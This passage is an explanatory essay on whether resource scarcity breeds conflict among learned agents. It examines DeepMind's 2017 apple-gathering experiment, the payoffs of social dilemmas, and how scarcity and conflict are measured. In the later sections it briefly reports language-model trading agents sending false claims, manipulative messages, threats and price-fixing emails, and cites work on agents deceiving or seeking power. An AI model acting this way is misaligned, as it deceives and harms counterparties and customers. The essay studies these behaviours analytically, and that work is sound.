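# Does resource scarcity make learned agents more prone to conflict than abundance does?

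## The claim and what is needed to test it

A learned agent is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from hand-written rules. Several learned agents in one environment may draw on the same resource, such as food in a game, computing time on a server, or stock in a market. They may leave each other alone or start to harm each other, and scarcity is a common explanation for the harm. In its simplest form, the claim is that making a resource scarcer, with everything else held fixed, will lead the agents that learn there to attack each other more.

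A resource is scarce when the agents could use more of it than there is. An attack is an action that harms or removes a rival in order to gain or keep the resource. Taking too much of a shared resource does not count as an attack, even if it leaves every agent worse off.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim is widely known mainly because of one experiment. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind had two agents gather apples in a simple video game, where each could temporarily remove the other by shooting it. The agents shot more when apples grew back slowly. The researchers wrote, cautiously, that conflict "may emerge from competition for scarce resources".

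Other accounts were looser. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's own version for the public (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), moved from the apple game to the hope of better understanding and controlling the economy, traffic systems and the planet's ecological health. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* opened with warnings from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about existential threats, then presented the game as an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines.

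*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) still makes a version of this claim, stating that conflict-of-interest behaviours "naturally emerge" when agents' individual objectives clash over limited resources at scale. In support, it reports that language models often put efficiency ahead of equality when they allocate resources, and that agents may deceive or seek power when their objectives clash with ethical norms. Neither finding, as the paper reports it, involves a comparison between scarce and plentiful resources.

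People were ready to believe the apple result because the idea behind it is old. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus argued that Alaric and Attila might fight for glory, but that the "true cause" of the great barbarian migrations was "a scarcity of food". In his account, the herding tribes began with plenty and multiplied until they were too numerous for their pasture. They were also drawn partly by the expectation of plunder in regions rich in corn, wine and oil. He therefore treated both hunger at home and wealth elsewhere as causes of war, and he admitted that he knew little of these peoples' detailed history. Still, a reader with this picture in mind will not find it odd that agents shoot when apples are scarce. DeepMind's public account introduces the other half of the result, that agents are peaceful when there are enough apples, with the words "rather naturally",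 and results that seem natural tend to get less checking than they need.

### How an agent learns to attack

The apple gatherers were reinforcement learners, agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. At each step, such an agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. In the apple game, each apple was worth 1. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from its observations, and in modern work it is usually a neural network. Nobody tells the agent which action is right. Training shifts the policy towards actions that reward has tended to follow.

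Reward can follow at once or much later, and the learner needs some way of weighing the two. The standard device is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay. What the agent tries to maximise from time *t* onwards is the return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of discounting. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ at 0, the agent is "myopic" and considers only the immediate reward.

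The discount factor γ matters a good deal for fighting because hitting a rival in the apple game earned no reward, only time alone with the apples afterwards. Suppose an agent that shoots misses one apple now but gets three extra apples ten steps later (the numbers are invented). Those three apples count as about 2.7 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.3 at γ = 0.8, so shooting is worthwhile only at the higher value, even though apples are equally scarce in both cases. A test of scarcity therefore has to hold the discount factor fixed as well as the layout of the game. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor attacked more readily.

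The delayed apples get connected to the shot through a running estimate. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the agents of 2017 kept a number *Q(s, a)*, their current guess at the return that would follow. Experience then corrected the guess:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward the agent received, *s′* is the situation that followed, the "max" term is the best the agent currently expects from there, and α sets how far each correction moves the estimate. Once the agent has found that it does well when the rival is gone, it gives those situations high estimates. Further corrections pass part of that value back, one step at a time, to the actions that led there, until firing also has a high estimate. During training the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one. The first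 shots are random actions, so the agent can learn to fire without hostility or even a notion of a rival.

When two agents learn at the same time, each one's environment includes the other, whose policy is also changing, whereas a lone learner's environment keeps the same rules throughout. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning, describes this as a moving target, because when one agent updates its policy, the best response for the other changes too. The same observed situation therefore calls for different actions at different times. Leibo and colleagues dealt with the problem in the simplest way, by letting each agent treat the other as part of the environment. Such an agent can learn that standing in a rival's line of fire leads to bad outcomes, but it cannot work out that holding fire today might teach the rival to hold fire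 tomorrow. Truces between people often rest on that kind of reasoning. Where a pair of learners ends up may also depend on chance events early in training, so a single run at each level of scarcity is weak evidence about the claim.

### The social dilemma

Two agents may fight even when both would collect more in peace. Game theory's standard explanation is the social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Leibo and colleagues' version, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies against the other, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so two suspects who reason this way each serve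 two years instead of one.

Four letters describe any game of this shape, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* sets them out. *R*, the reward, is what each player gets if both cooperate. *P*, the punishment, is what each gets if both defect. *T*, the temptation, goes to a player who defects alone, and *S*, the sucker's payoff, to a player who cooperates alone. Leibo and colleagues give a small numerical case, in which the first number in each cell belongs to player one and higher is better:

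| | Player two cooperates | Player two defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player one cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player one defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

So *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *S* = 0 and *T* = 4. For a game to be a social dilemma in their sense, mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (*R* > *P*), being exploited (*R* > *S*), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2*R* > *T* + *S*, here 6 against 4). There must also be a reason to defect. One is greed (*T* > *R*), when exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one. Another is fear (*P* > *S*), when defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with one. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt has only fear.

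For the apple gatherers, cooperating means picking apples in peace and defecting means trying to knock the other agent out. Because neither is a single move, the experimenters had to classify whole policies as peaceful or aggressive by how often the agents fired, then play the policies against each other to estimate the four payoffs.

Scarcity matters through its effect on those payoffs. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, an agent gains nothing by having the field to itself, so *T* does not exceed *R* and there is no greed motive. If apples are few, it does gain from a rival's absence. The claim is that scarcity widens the gap between *T* and *R*, or between *P* and *S*, enough to change what agents learn. This is plausible but need not hold, because a field with fewer apples also offers less to win.

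### Three questions under one claim

The claim that "scarcity breeds conflict" can be about a simulation, people, or deployed AI systems, and each version needs different evidence. DeepMind's public account mixes these versions in describing tests of interventions on systems of interacting agents, "both human and artificial", and the press coverage mixed them much more freely.

Whether scarcity raises conflict in a given simulation is the easiest question to settle, because the experimenter controls how fast the resource comes back and can rerun the simulation at will. The test requires new agents at each of several levels of scarcity, many runs at each level, and a count of attacks relative to the time or opportunities available for them. The difficulty is changing scarcity without changing anything else. When the resource becomes rarer, agents also have more idle time, and they may attack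 more simply because they have nothing better to do.

Even a clear result holds only for the game that produced it. Leibo and colleagues report that larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in the apple game and more cooperative in a hunting game, with the same learning method. If the effect of network size can reverse from one game to the next, the effect of scarcity might too. They also say their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", as opposed to conscious deliberation.

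Researchers can't randomly assign scarcity to people, so to test whether it raises conflict they rely on natural experiments. These use a change that nobody in the conflict chose, such as a drought, to separate cause from correlation. But a drought may also displace people, bring in aid or empty the treasury that pays the police, which makes the effect of scarcity itself hard to isolate. The findings are contested. Even if they agreed, they might not apply to learned agents, because people have kin, laws and long memories, and a network that has only ever gathered apples has none of these.

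Deployed AI systems are increasingly language-model agents, which are large language models that receive their situation as text and choose actions. Testing whether scarcity would raise conflict among them requires giving them the tools and permissions they would have in use, varying the supply of some resource, and comparing how much they harm rivals.

Much recent work that seems to answer this question measures overuse of a shared resource rather than conflict between agents. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied AI agents that repeatedly decide whether to try for a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are. When the resource was scarce, a mix of different models and the use of reinforcement learning both made dangerous overload, in which too many agents try at once, more likely. *Emergent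 Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem among five service agents (for image, text, video, code and voice) that request computing power from one server. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they can exceed what the server can supply. Operators have good reason to worry about both problems, but either can occur without any agent attacking another.

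*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) comes closer. It cites research in which scarcity worsened people's deliberation and increased antisocial conduct towards competitors, notes that whether this operates in language-model agents "is untested", and looks for the effect among trading agents. Agents whose stock was in the lowest quarter for the run had 1.58 times the odds of sending misaligned messages, such as misstatements (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). The association held in several checks, including comparisons of each agent with itself. It shrank to 1.36 and 1.31 when either of two other AI models judged the messages, and to 1.10 under a stricter standard built on three judges. All three of those intervals include 1, the value for no difference. Low stock also arose in the course of trading, so agents that ran short may have differed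 in other ways. The result is suggestive, but a misleading message falls well short of an attack, and the study could not tell whether the agents misstated things to obtain goods or checked less carefully under load.

A yes or no to any one of these questions therefore doesn't settle the others. The apple gatherers began with random moves and learned only from gathering apples. A language-model agent starts with habits from human writing and later training, which might make it more likely to fight over a shortage or much less likely. The people who run it can also change the situation. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* suggests priority queues or caps on how much any agent may take. Even if drought never caused wars, a badly designed market for computing time could still reward sabotage.

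The first step in testing the claim is to examine the apple experiment and what its agents could and could not do. The second is to define "scarce" and "conflict", since changing the definitions can change the answer. The third is to work out what the incentives predict before looking at further results, so that those results can contradict the prediction. The later experiments follow, first on reinforcement learners and then on language-model agents. These can then be compared with human cases where violence followed shortage, cases where it followed plenty, and the institutions that kept some shortages peaceful. The question of whether competition among deployed AI systems would escalate comes last because answering it draws on all the earlier steps.

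## The 2017 experiment in which agents fought over apples

Leibo and colleagues built the apple game, Gathering, mainly to fill a gap in the theory of social dilemmas, not to study scarcity. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates or defects in one move. Most real dilemmas play out over many small actions, so people have to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as choose between them, and one may be much harder to learn than the other. The researchers called games like this sequential social dilemmas. They trained agents on two of them and recorded how behavior changed as they varied first the games and then the agents. The scarcity result is one of several they reported.

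### The rules and the learners

Two agents move around a two-dimensional grid with apples on it. At each step an agent can move forward, backward, left or right, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. A collected apple disappears and grows back after a set number of steps. An agent hit twice by the beam is "tagged" and removed from the game for a set time. Tagging earns no points.

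Each agent acted on its current view, a coloured picture of the grid reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side, with itself in blue and its rival in red. A neural network called a deep Q-network turned the picture into eight numbers, the estimates *Q(s, a)* for the eight actions. The networks in Gathering were very small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Each agent had its own network and learned only from its own points. All its actions were random at the start of training, and the random share fell steadily to one in ten. An episode lasted 1,000 steps and training lasted 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes.

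The agents had no memory of earlier steps. In the Bloomberg story *Google just found the one question it can't yet answer*, Kahn (2017) reported Leibo's explanation that, without short-term memory, the agents could not infer anything about each other's intent. When a tagged agent came back into play, its view of the grid did not show that its rival had shot it, so the agents were not firing in revenge.

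### Slow apples and long absences

The researchers varied two settings. One was the number of steps before an apple grew back, which sets how scarce apples are. The other was the number of steps for which a tagged agent stayed out, which they called the conflict cost. For each combination they trained agents in that environment and then measured how aggressive the agents had become:

$$\text{aggression} = \frac{\text{number of times the agent fires the beam}}{\text{number of steps with both agents in play}}$$

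Leibo and colleagues treat the ratio as a proxy for aggression. One reason to do so is that it counts a shot into empty space the same as a hit.

Agents fired often where apples were slow to return and a tagged rival stayed away for long, and less where apples came back quickly. The paper is a little unclear about how the two settings fit together. In the main text, the researchers report high aggression for scarce apples *or* long absences and lower aggression for plentiful apples *or* short absences, so a game with scarce apples and short absences fits both descriptions. In the caption to their main plot, they write of environments that "combine" scarcity with costly action. The caption must be nearer the truth, because tagging a rival would be pointless if it came straight back, however rare the apples were.

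So scarcity did not produce the shooting by itself, even here. It needed a weapon that kept the rival away long enough to matter.

In Gathering, a higher conflict cost makes agents fight more, because the cost falls on the agent that gets hit and the attacker benefits. Suppose the grid produces one apple every five steps and the two agents normally share the crop equally (again, the numbers are invented). Removing the rival for 10 steps gives the attacker one extra apple, and removing it for 50 steps gives it five, but the attacker spends about two steps firing in both cases.

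A longer absence also makes it worse to be the victim. For these agents, shooting first was the better protection, because a rival without memory cannot return restraint. People might instead hold back for fear of reprisal. "Conflict cost" is therefore an unfortunate name, because a reader who takes it to mean what an attacker loses will get the result backwards.

The differences between environments appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the firing rate, it nearly always raised it. This suggests that the shooting was not a clumsy early phase that agents would outgrow with more training, at least over 40 million steps. The reliability of the result is harder to judge because the researchers do not state how many pairs they trained at each setting or how much the pairs differed. The same pattern did appear when they changed the size of the network, which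 makes the result somewhat more credible.

### Was it really a dilemma?

Leibo and colleagues estimated the four payoffs *R*, *P*, *S* and *T* for each combination of settings to find out whether the agents were in a social dilemma. A high firing rate doesn't show this, because shooting might have left both agents better off or been a habit that benefited neither.

They began by collecting two sets of trained policies. Policies from environments with plentiful apples and short absences served as the cooperators, written *C* below, and policies from environments with scarce apples and long absences served as the defectors, written *D*. They then drew a cooperator and a defector for each player, matched the policies against each other for an episode, and wrote down the points. They repeated this with new draws until the averages settled. If *V(a, b)* is the average score of an agent with policy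 *a* whose rival has policy *b*, the four payoffs are:

$$R = V(C,C), \quad S = V(C,D), \quad T = V(D,C), \quad P = V(D,D)$$

They used these to compute the greed motive, *T* − *R*, and the fear motive, *P* − *S*. Some settings produced no dilemma, either because mutual peace was no better than mutual attack or because neither motive was present. Most of the dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both motives were present.

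Greed gives an agent a reason to shoot because an aggressive agent facing a peaceful one can clear the field and take all the apples. Fear gives it another reason, because an agent facing an aggressive opponent does better by shooting back. The researchers explain that two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one still spends time out of the game but never gets the field to itself. *P* is therefore higher than *S*, and an agent can have good reason to shoot even if it would have preferred that both stay peaceful.

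This analysis supports the view that the shooting had a strategic basis, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that it labels agents only by how they were trained, as "cooperators" if apples were plentiful and "defectors" if they were scarce. To estimate the payoffs at intermediate levels of scarcity, the researchers used policies trained at the two extremes, and agents trained at an intermediate level might have learned something else. Leibo and colleagues concede that cooperativeness comes in degrees and that their two sets of policies may not cover every possible policy.

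The other is that policies trained apart may play badly together. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also from DeepMind, measured this by training several pairs of agents under conditions identical except for the random seed, then swapping partners. In laser tag, a game that awards a point for each tag, the average score with the new partners was 34% lower on one map and 72% lower on another. In a version of Gathering with no tagging it was only 0.3% lower, presumably because picking apples requires no adjustment to the other agent. The scarcity experiment's version of Gathering has both apples and a tagging beam, so the drop there would probably be somewhere in between. Of the four payoff estimates, *R*, the payoff when two apple-pickers meet, is probably the most trustworthy, because the other three involve an aggressor.

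### Changing the agents instead of the apples

Leibo and colleagues then changed the learners themselves, in Gathering and in a second game called Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are that close. Defecting means catching the prey alone.

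| Change to the learner | Shooting in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Gives more weight to future reward | More | More |
| Learns from a larger store of experience | Less | Less |
| Has a larger neural network | More | Less |

When apples were very plentiful, even the agents that gave future reward the most weight did not learn to attack, because a single agent could not keep up with the apples anyway. The researchers call such settings "paradisiacal". This may be the paper's most useful result for testing the claim about scarcity, since it identifies a level of supply at which the motive to attack disappears rather than just weakening.

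Each agent trains its network on samples drawn from a store of experience, which holds its past steps. The researchers compared stores of 100,000 and one million steps. An agent with the larger store trains on more of its rival's behaviour, and they suggest that this improves its dodging more than its aim. If dodging improves faster, shots are less effective and agents shoot less. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but they report no separate measurement of dodging. Whatever the explanation, two pairs of agents facing the same shortage of apples can differ in aggression because their stores differ in size.

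The effect of network size drew the most attention, and Leibo and colleagues explain it by how hard each behavior is to learn. An agent can gather apples while nearly ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to track a moving target, line up and hit it twice. A larger network can learn to do that, while a smaller one may struggle. In Wolfpack, larger networks hunted together more because cooperation is the harder behavior to learn. A wolf can catch prey alone without coordinating, but to hunt together, either the wolves must find each other before setting off, or one must find the prey and wait for the other.

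On this account, the extra capacity made agents better at whatever was hard and worth doing, without making them more hostile. One could test this by giving the agents a beam that needs no aiming. If the explanation is right, the small networks should then attack about as much as the large ones. The paper does not include this experiment.

Wolfpack does not test the effect of scarcity again, because the researchers varied the group bonus and the distance within which wolves shared a capture, not the supply of prey. It does show that a table of payoffs can miss something important, since both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas (Wolfpack also produced cases of Chicken and Stag Hunt), yet the same change to the agents pushed behaviour in opposite directions. In Johnson's work on overload, the direction depended on supply. Mixing models and letting them learn made overload worse under scarcity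 but reduced it almost to zero when the resource was abundant. In both studies, what more capable agents do depends on the situation they are in.

### From the paper to the headlines

In the paper, Leibo and colleagues present their cautious conclusion about scarcity as something the Gathering game "predicts", wording that suits a claim about a model. Their account for DeepMind's public blog is less precise. They describe the effect of fewer apples but omit how long a tagged rival stays away, the condition that made shooting worthwhile. They also present the trained agents as an approximation to "homo economicus", the perfectly rational, self-interested person of economic theory, although in the paper they had compared the same agents to animals forming habits.

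News coverage added its own errors, the most common of which was about timing. In Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation*, the pair starts out peacefully and turns aggressive "as the fruit pile dwindled". ScienceAlert told the story the same way. These accounts suggest that agents used to plenty turned on each other as food ran out. The researchers actually compared agents that had learned in different environments, each with its own fixed rate of regrowth. Cutting a peaceful pair's supply of apples and watching what it did would be a good experiment, and closer to what people worry about, but the researchers didn't do that.

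An agent in Gathering could not detect that it was losing, because it observed only the nearby grid and neither score, but ScienceAlert also reported that DeepMind's system turned "highly aggressive" when it "feels like it's about to lose". Firing rose with scarcity for both small and large networks, although the same article reported that aggression set in only with the more complex ones. The large networks fired more at each level of scarcity.

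The network-size result was misreported elsewhere too, partly because of the blog post's wording. Its sentence about larger networks tagging more "no matter how we vary the scarcity of apples" is easy to misread as meaning that scarcity made no difference to them. Hess, in *Smarter Robots Are More Likely to Stab Each Other in the Back*, took it to mean that the smarter agents disabled their rivals even when they had no need to. His article also reports that larger networks cooperated more in Wolfpack, which contradicts its headline. Gizmodo's *Google Test Of AI's Killer Instinct Shows We Should Be Very Careful* also has an alarming title, but its summary is fairly accurate. REINS's *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, rightly insists that everything depends on the game, but it attributes each game's network-size result to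 the other.

Coverage had become more extreme by the following year, when a columnist in The Washington Times (2018) wrote that the systems would shoot "to injure, stop or even kill". In Gathering, however, a tagged agent only misses a few turns. IFLScience quoted the paper's condition about costly action, which most of the coverage had left out.

Every agent in Gathering had the same gun, and how much they used it depended on the apples, on how long a hit lasted and on details of the learner, the last of which a payoff table would not have predicted. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, missed this comparison when he asked what we learn from agents shooting in a game that allows shooting, and answered "nothing at all". He argued that people who don't want AI agents to shoot shouldn't give them guns. He is right that the shooting itself is no surprise. Morris (2017), in *Google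 is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, was wrong to infer from it that smart robots have no inherent hesitation about harming each other, or presumably people, because we can learn little about agents in general from one that has never had any reason to hesitate.

Leibo told Wired, in a comment HuffPost UK repeated, that the model shows some aspects of human-like behaviour can come from environment and learning. Kenneth Payne, who writes on strategy and war, interpreted the result more narrowly. In *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines* (2017), he argued that the agents fought, but not for the reasons people do. On his account, human cooperation and fighting developed together through long conflict between groups in which survival was at stake, and that history left people with empathy, suspicion of outsiders and a talent for guessing what others believe. The agents had none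 of this, and they could not starve, since a shortage of apples only lowered their scores. Payne still expected groups of AI systems to face similar problems over scarce resources, but he left open how they would respond.

### What two agents and a beam cannot show

The 2017 experiment had only two agents, so an agent that removed its rival had the whole field to itself. With ten agents, an attacker would share the benefit of each hit with everyone still in play, but only the attacker would lose the time spent shooting. Agents in larger groups could also form alliances or intervene in others' fights. The 2017 result therefore doesn't show whether scarcity would still lead to shooting in a larger group.

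The agents also had no way to make a deal, since none of the eight actions hands over an apple, sends a message or marks out a territory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the experiment as earlier work on dilemmas in which agents react to each other over time, with "complex dynamics of trust and retaliation". Games of this type allow such dynamics, but agents without memory can hardly take part in them. At most, they could have drifted into keeping to separate parts of the grid. Programs written by language models have done this by design. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write the code for ten agents in Gathering, and when the models received measures of group welfare along with the score, they produced code that divided up the territory and never fired. He kept the regrowth time of apples fixed, so his result is not direct evidence about scarcity,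 but it shows that agents can handle this game without shooting.

Firing the beam took one step. It used up no apples, brought no penalty and did not add to the agent's existing risk of being shot. A step is worth least when apples are slow to return, so making apples scarcer also reduced what an agent gave up by firing. Where an attack uses up part of the resource, or damages it, greater scarcity could just as well discourage fighting.

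Finally, Gathering is one game with one kind of learner, and its apples are an unusual resource. Each apple grows back on schedule however many the agents pick, so they cannot ruin the supply by taking too much, as people can with fish, pasture and groundwater. An agent could therefore treat its rival purely as a competitor for the next apple, without considering whether any would be left.

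## Deciding what is scarce and what counts as conflict

Leibo and colleagues made apples scarcer in Gathering by lengthening the fixed time they took to grow back, and counted firing a beam at another agent as conflict. A tester could create a shortage or define conflict in many other ways. The same agents can look peaceful under one set of choices and aggressive under another, so two studies that both report an effect of scarcity may have found quite different things.

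### Ways to make a resource scarce

A tester can limit the total stock of a resource or its renewal rate, which is how fast it comes back after agents take it. This choice affects how long an attacker benefits from removing a rival. If a field holds 100 apples that never return, the benefit ends when the last apple is gone, whereas if a new apple appears every five steps, it lasts until the game ends. A small stock also runs out early, so two runs of equal length may differ in how long agents had anything to fight over.

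In nature, how fast a resource renews often depends on how much of it is left. A fish population, for example, regrows from the fish that people leave in the water. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) includes this effect in the commons game, a relative of Gathering. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch picked bare stays bare until the game restarts. The agents therefore cause the shortage themselves by picking too fast.

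Cause and effect are hard to separate because the agents' behavior changes how scarce the resource is. Agents in the commons game have a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps. Late in training they used it more and more, which left fewer agents picking apples at any moment, and the apples recovered. A comparison of apple numbers and beam use over that period would show more conflict when apples were plentiful, but the conflict had helped to produce the abundance. To learn how scarcity affects agents, an experimenter has to vary something the agents cannot affect.

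A shortage can also come from the number of users. For AI agents, Johnson used the capacity-to-population ratio, which is the number of agents a resource can serve at once divided by the total number of agents. Biologists use roughly the inverse. Grant, Levitt and Gaboury (2000), in *Competitor-to-resource ratio, a general formulation of operational sex ratio*, studied male Japanese medaka, a small fish, competing for food or for females. They varied the number of competitors per unit of resource from 0.5 to 8. Aggression per fish was low below one competitor per unit, highest at about two, and lower again beyond that. A study that compared only two levels of scarcity could therefore find that scarcity increases or decreases aggression, depending on the levels chosen, so a study needs more than two. Having more competitors also reduced aggression whatever the ratio, so removing food and adding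 fish are not interchangeable.

Homer-Dixon (1994), in *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict*, distinguished three sources of shortage among people: a falling supply, a growing population that divides the supply into smaller shares, and unequal distribution, which leaves some groups short whatever the total. A small invented case shows why the source matters. Four agents share 12 apples equally, three each. An agent's share could drop to two in any of these ways:

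- The supply falls to eight apples.
- Two more agents arrive.
- One agent takes six apples and leaves the other three agents with two each.

An agent with two apples is equally short whatever the source of the scarcity, but its reasons to attack differ. If newcomers have arrived, it has five rivals instead of three, so removing one frees a smaller part of the field. If one agent has taken six apples, that agent is an obvious target. The sources of scarcity also interact. Homer-Dixon used the term "resource capture" for cases in which a falling supply and a growing population encourage powerful groups to take a larger share. An experimenter who cuts the supply in a game where strong agents can hoard may therefore end up studying inequality.

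Homer-Dixon also argued that scarcity is partly subjective, because it depends on what people want as well as on physical limits. For a reinforcement learner, the reward determines demand. The same field of apples could be scarce for an agent that earns a point for every apple and abundant for one that stops earning points after ten.

Where the resource lies affects whether anyone can guard it. Perolat and colleagues found that takings were more unequal on maps where agents could shut others out of part of the field. Mildner, Lauster and Wodni describe a similar contrast in *Scarcity and Abundance Revisited*, a review of research on resources and civil conflict. Oil comes from a few sites that a government can hold, whereas timber and river diamonds are spread over wide areas that rebels can reach. Halving the supply by emptying half the map therefore also changes how easy the rest is to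 defend.

Predictability matters for a related reason. According to theory borrowed from the study of animals, foragers should defend territory where food is abundant and predictable, because such a patch is worth the effort of guarding. But *Territoriality Among Human Foragers* (Cashdan, 1983) compared published accounts of four Bushman groups and found that the most territorial ones lived where resources were sparsest and most variable. Because sparsity and variability occurred together, the comparison cannot show which mattered. A simulation can separate them by making apples return after exactly 20 steps in one version and after a random delay averaging 20 steps in another.

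Finally, an agent that runs out of a resource may lose a few points or cease to exist. A reinforcement learner that can starve stands to lose all its future reward, so it may learn to take risks over food that an agent in Gathering would not. Language-model agents can face both kinds of loss at once. In the trading simulation behind *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, an agent that cannot pay its daily fee for ten days in a row is shut down, while an agent with empty vending machines only misses sales. The study's measure of scarcity, stock in the lowest quarter for the run, is closer to missed sales than to survival. By that definition, every run contained some scarcity, however well supplied its agents were. When the study instead used falling revenue as a measure of hardship, the odds of a misaligned message were 0.85 times as high, with an interval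 from 0.28 to 2.45, which is too wide to show an effect in either direction.

### Attempts, hits and harm

The simplest thing to count is attempts, as Leibo and colleagues did with shots. Perolat and colleagues measured consequences instead. Their "peace" score is the average number of agents in play at each step:

$$P = \frac{NT - \text{total steps that agents spent removed}}{T}$$

Here *N* is the number of agents and *T* the number of steps. With 12 agents and 1,000 steps, 40 removals of 25 steps each lower the score from 12 to 11. If the experimenter doubled the length of each removal, the score would drop to 10 even if the agents fired the same number of shots. Hits and removals also depend on skill, since an agent that learns to aim better will remove more rivals without firing more often.

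Even when testers agree on which events count as conflict, the result can depend on what they divide the number of events by. Suppose one pair of agents has scarce apples and another has abundant apples, and each pair plays for 1,000 steps. A removed agent is out of the game for 25 steps. The scarce pair fires 200 shots and the abundant pair fires 300. But the scarce pair hits more often, so one agent or the other is out for 600 steps and both are present for only 400, compared with 900 for the abundant pair. An agent in play picks an apple every 30 steps when apples are scarce and every four steps when they are abundant.

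| Measure | Scarce run | Abundant run | Which looks more violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shots | 200 | 300 | Abundant |
| Shots per step with both agents present | 0.50 | 0.33 | Scarce |
| Removals | 24 | 4 | Scarce |
| Apples the removed agents missed | 20 | 25 | Abundant |

The rate of shooting is closer to what the claim about scarcity means than the number of shots is, because it measures how readily agents fire when they have a target, not just how much shooting occurs. The scarce run does more damage if the tester counts removals but less if the tester counts missed apples, since a removed agent misses few apples when there are few to pick.

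A rate is misleading if its numerator and denominator cover different steps. If the scarce pair fired 80 of its 200 shots while one agent was away, only the other 120 should be divided by the 400 steps when both were present. The rate then falls to 0.30, below the abundant pair's 0.33 (assuming the abundant pair fired all its shots with both present). Leibo and colleagues do not make clear whether their rate excludes shots fired while one agent was away.

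### Theft, threats and overuse

Agents can steal from each other only if the game lets them own something. In Gathering, an apple belongs to nobody until an agent picks it, and then it is gone, so no agent can rob another. In a game where agents carried food, scarcity might lead them to rob rivals instead of removing them, and a tester who counted only removals would report that conflict had fallen. Among people, ownership is often part of the dispute. In Homer-Dixon's account of the Senegal River valley in 1989, the Mauritanian government seized the property of people it expelled, and some of them then raided across the border to get their cattle back. A count of raids would leave out the government's seizures.

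Threats are hard to interpret because a credible threat can make an attack unnecessary, so threats may rise while attacks fall. The trading study classifies an email by what its text does, such as threatening or deceiving, whether or not the sender acts on it. It also puts threats in the same "misaligned" category as false claims, manipulation and price-fixing. About 65% of the emails in that category contained false claims. Price-fixing is cooperation between rivals at their customers' expense, so a rise in "misaligned" emails could even mean that rivals were cooperating more.

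Overuse needs to be measured separately from fighting because one can fall while the other rises. Perolat and colleagues measured it by the average time at which agents collected apples, which is later if the supply lasts. In the commons game, the apples lasted longer as the agents removed each other more, and a single score for both would have obscured the two changes.

Overuse may not harm every agent. In Johnson's experiment, agents scored a point if they held back when too many others tried for the resource. When there was room for only one of the seven agents, the system overloaded 91.5% of the time, but in the version where agents formed groups, those that tended to follow their own model's forecast of demand won 84.2% of the time.

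### When a language model assigns the labels

A game can log every shot, but deciding whether an email is a threat takes interpretation, which researchers often leave to another language model. That model's mistakes matter most when the behavior being counted is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are threats, and the model catches 45 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. It then flags about 93 messages, more than half of them harmless. If scarcity doubled the number of real threats to 100, the number of flags would rise only to 135, an increase of less than half.

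Mistakes that depend on scarcity are worse, because they can make scarcity appear to have an effect when it has none. An agent that is out of stock has good reason to write urgently, and a judge may mistake the urgency for pressure. The trading study's definition of manipulation includes "artificial urgency", so the judge has to decide whether the sender's hurry is real. Hiding the stock figures from the judge helps only a little, since the email may mention the shortage. It is better to have people label a sample of messages from scarce conditions and another from abundant ones, then check whether the judge errs equally often in both.

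High overall agreement between judges can hide disagreement about harmful messages, because most messages are harmless and easy to classify. In the trading study, two replacement judges each agreed with the original judge on at least 93% of all emails, but agreement was just under three quarters among emails flagged as misaligned.

### Records of human conflict

Nobody records every act of violence in a war, so researchers who study conflict among people mostly rely on databases compiled from news and other reports. Each database has a rule for what to include.

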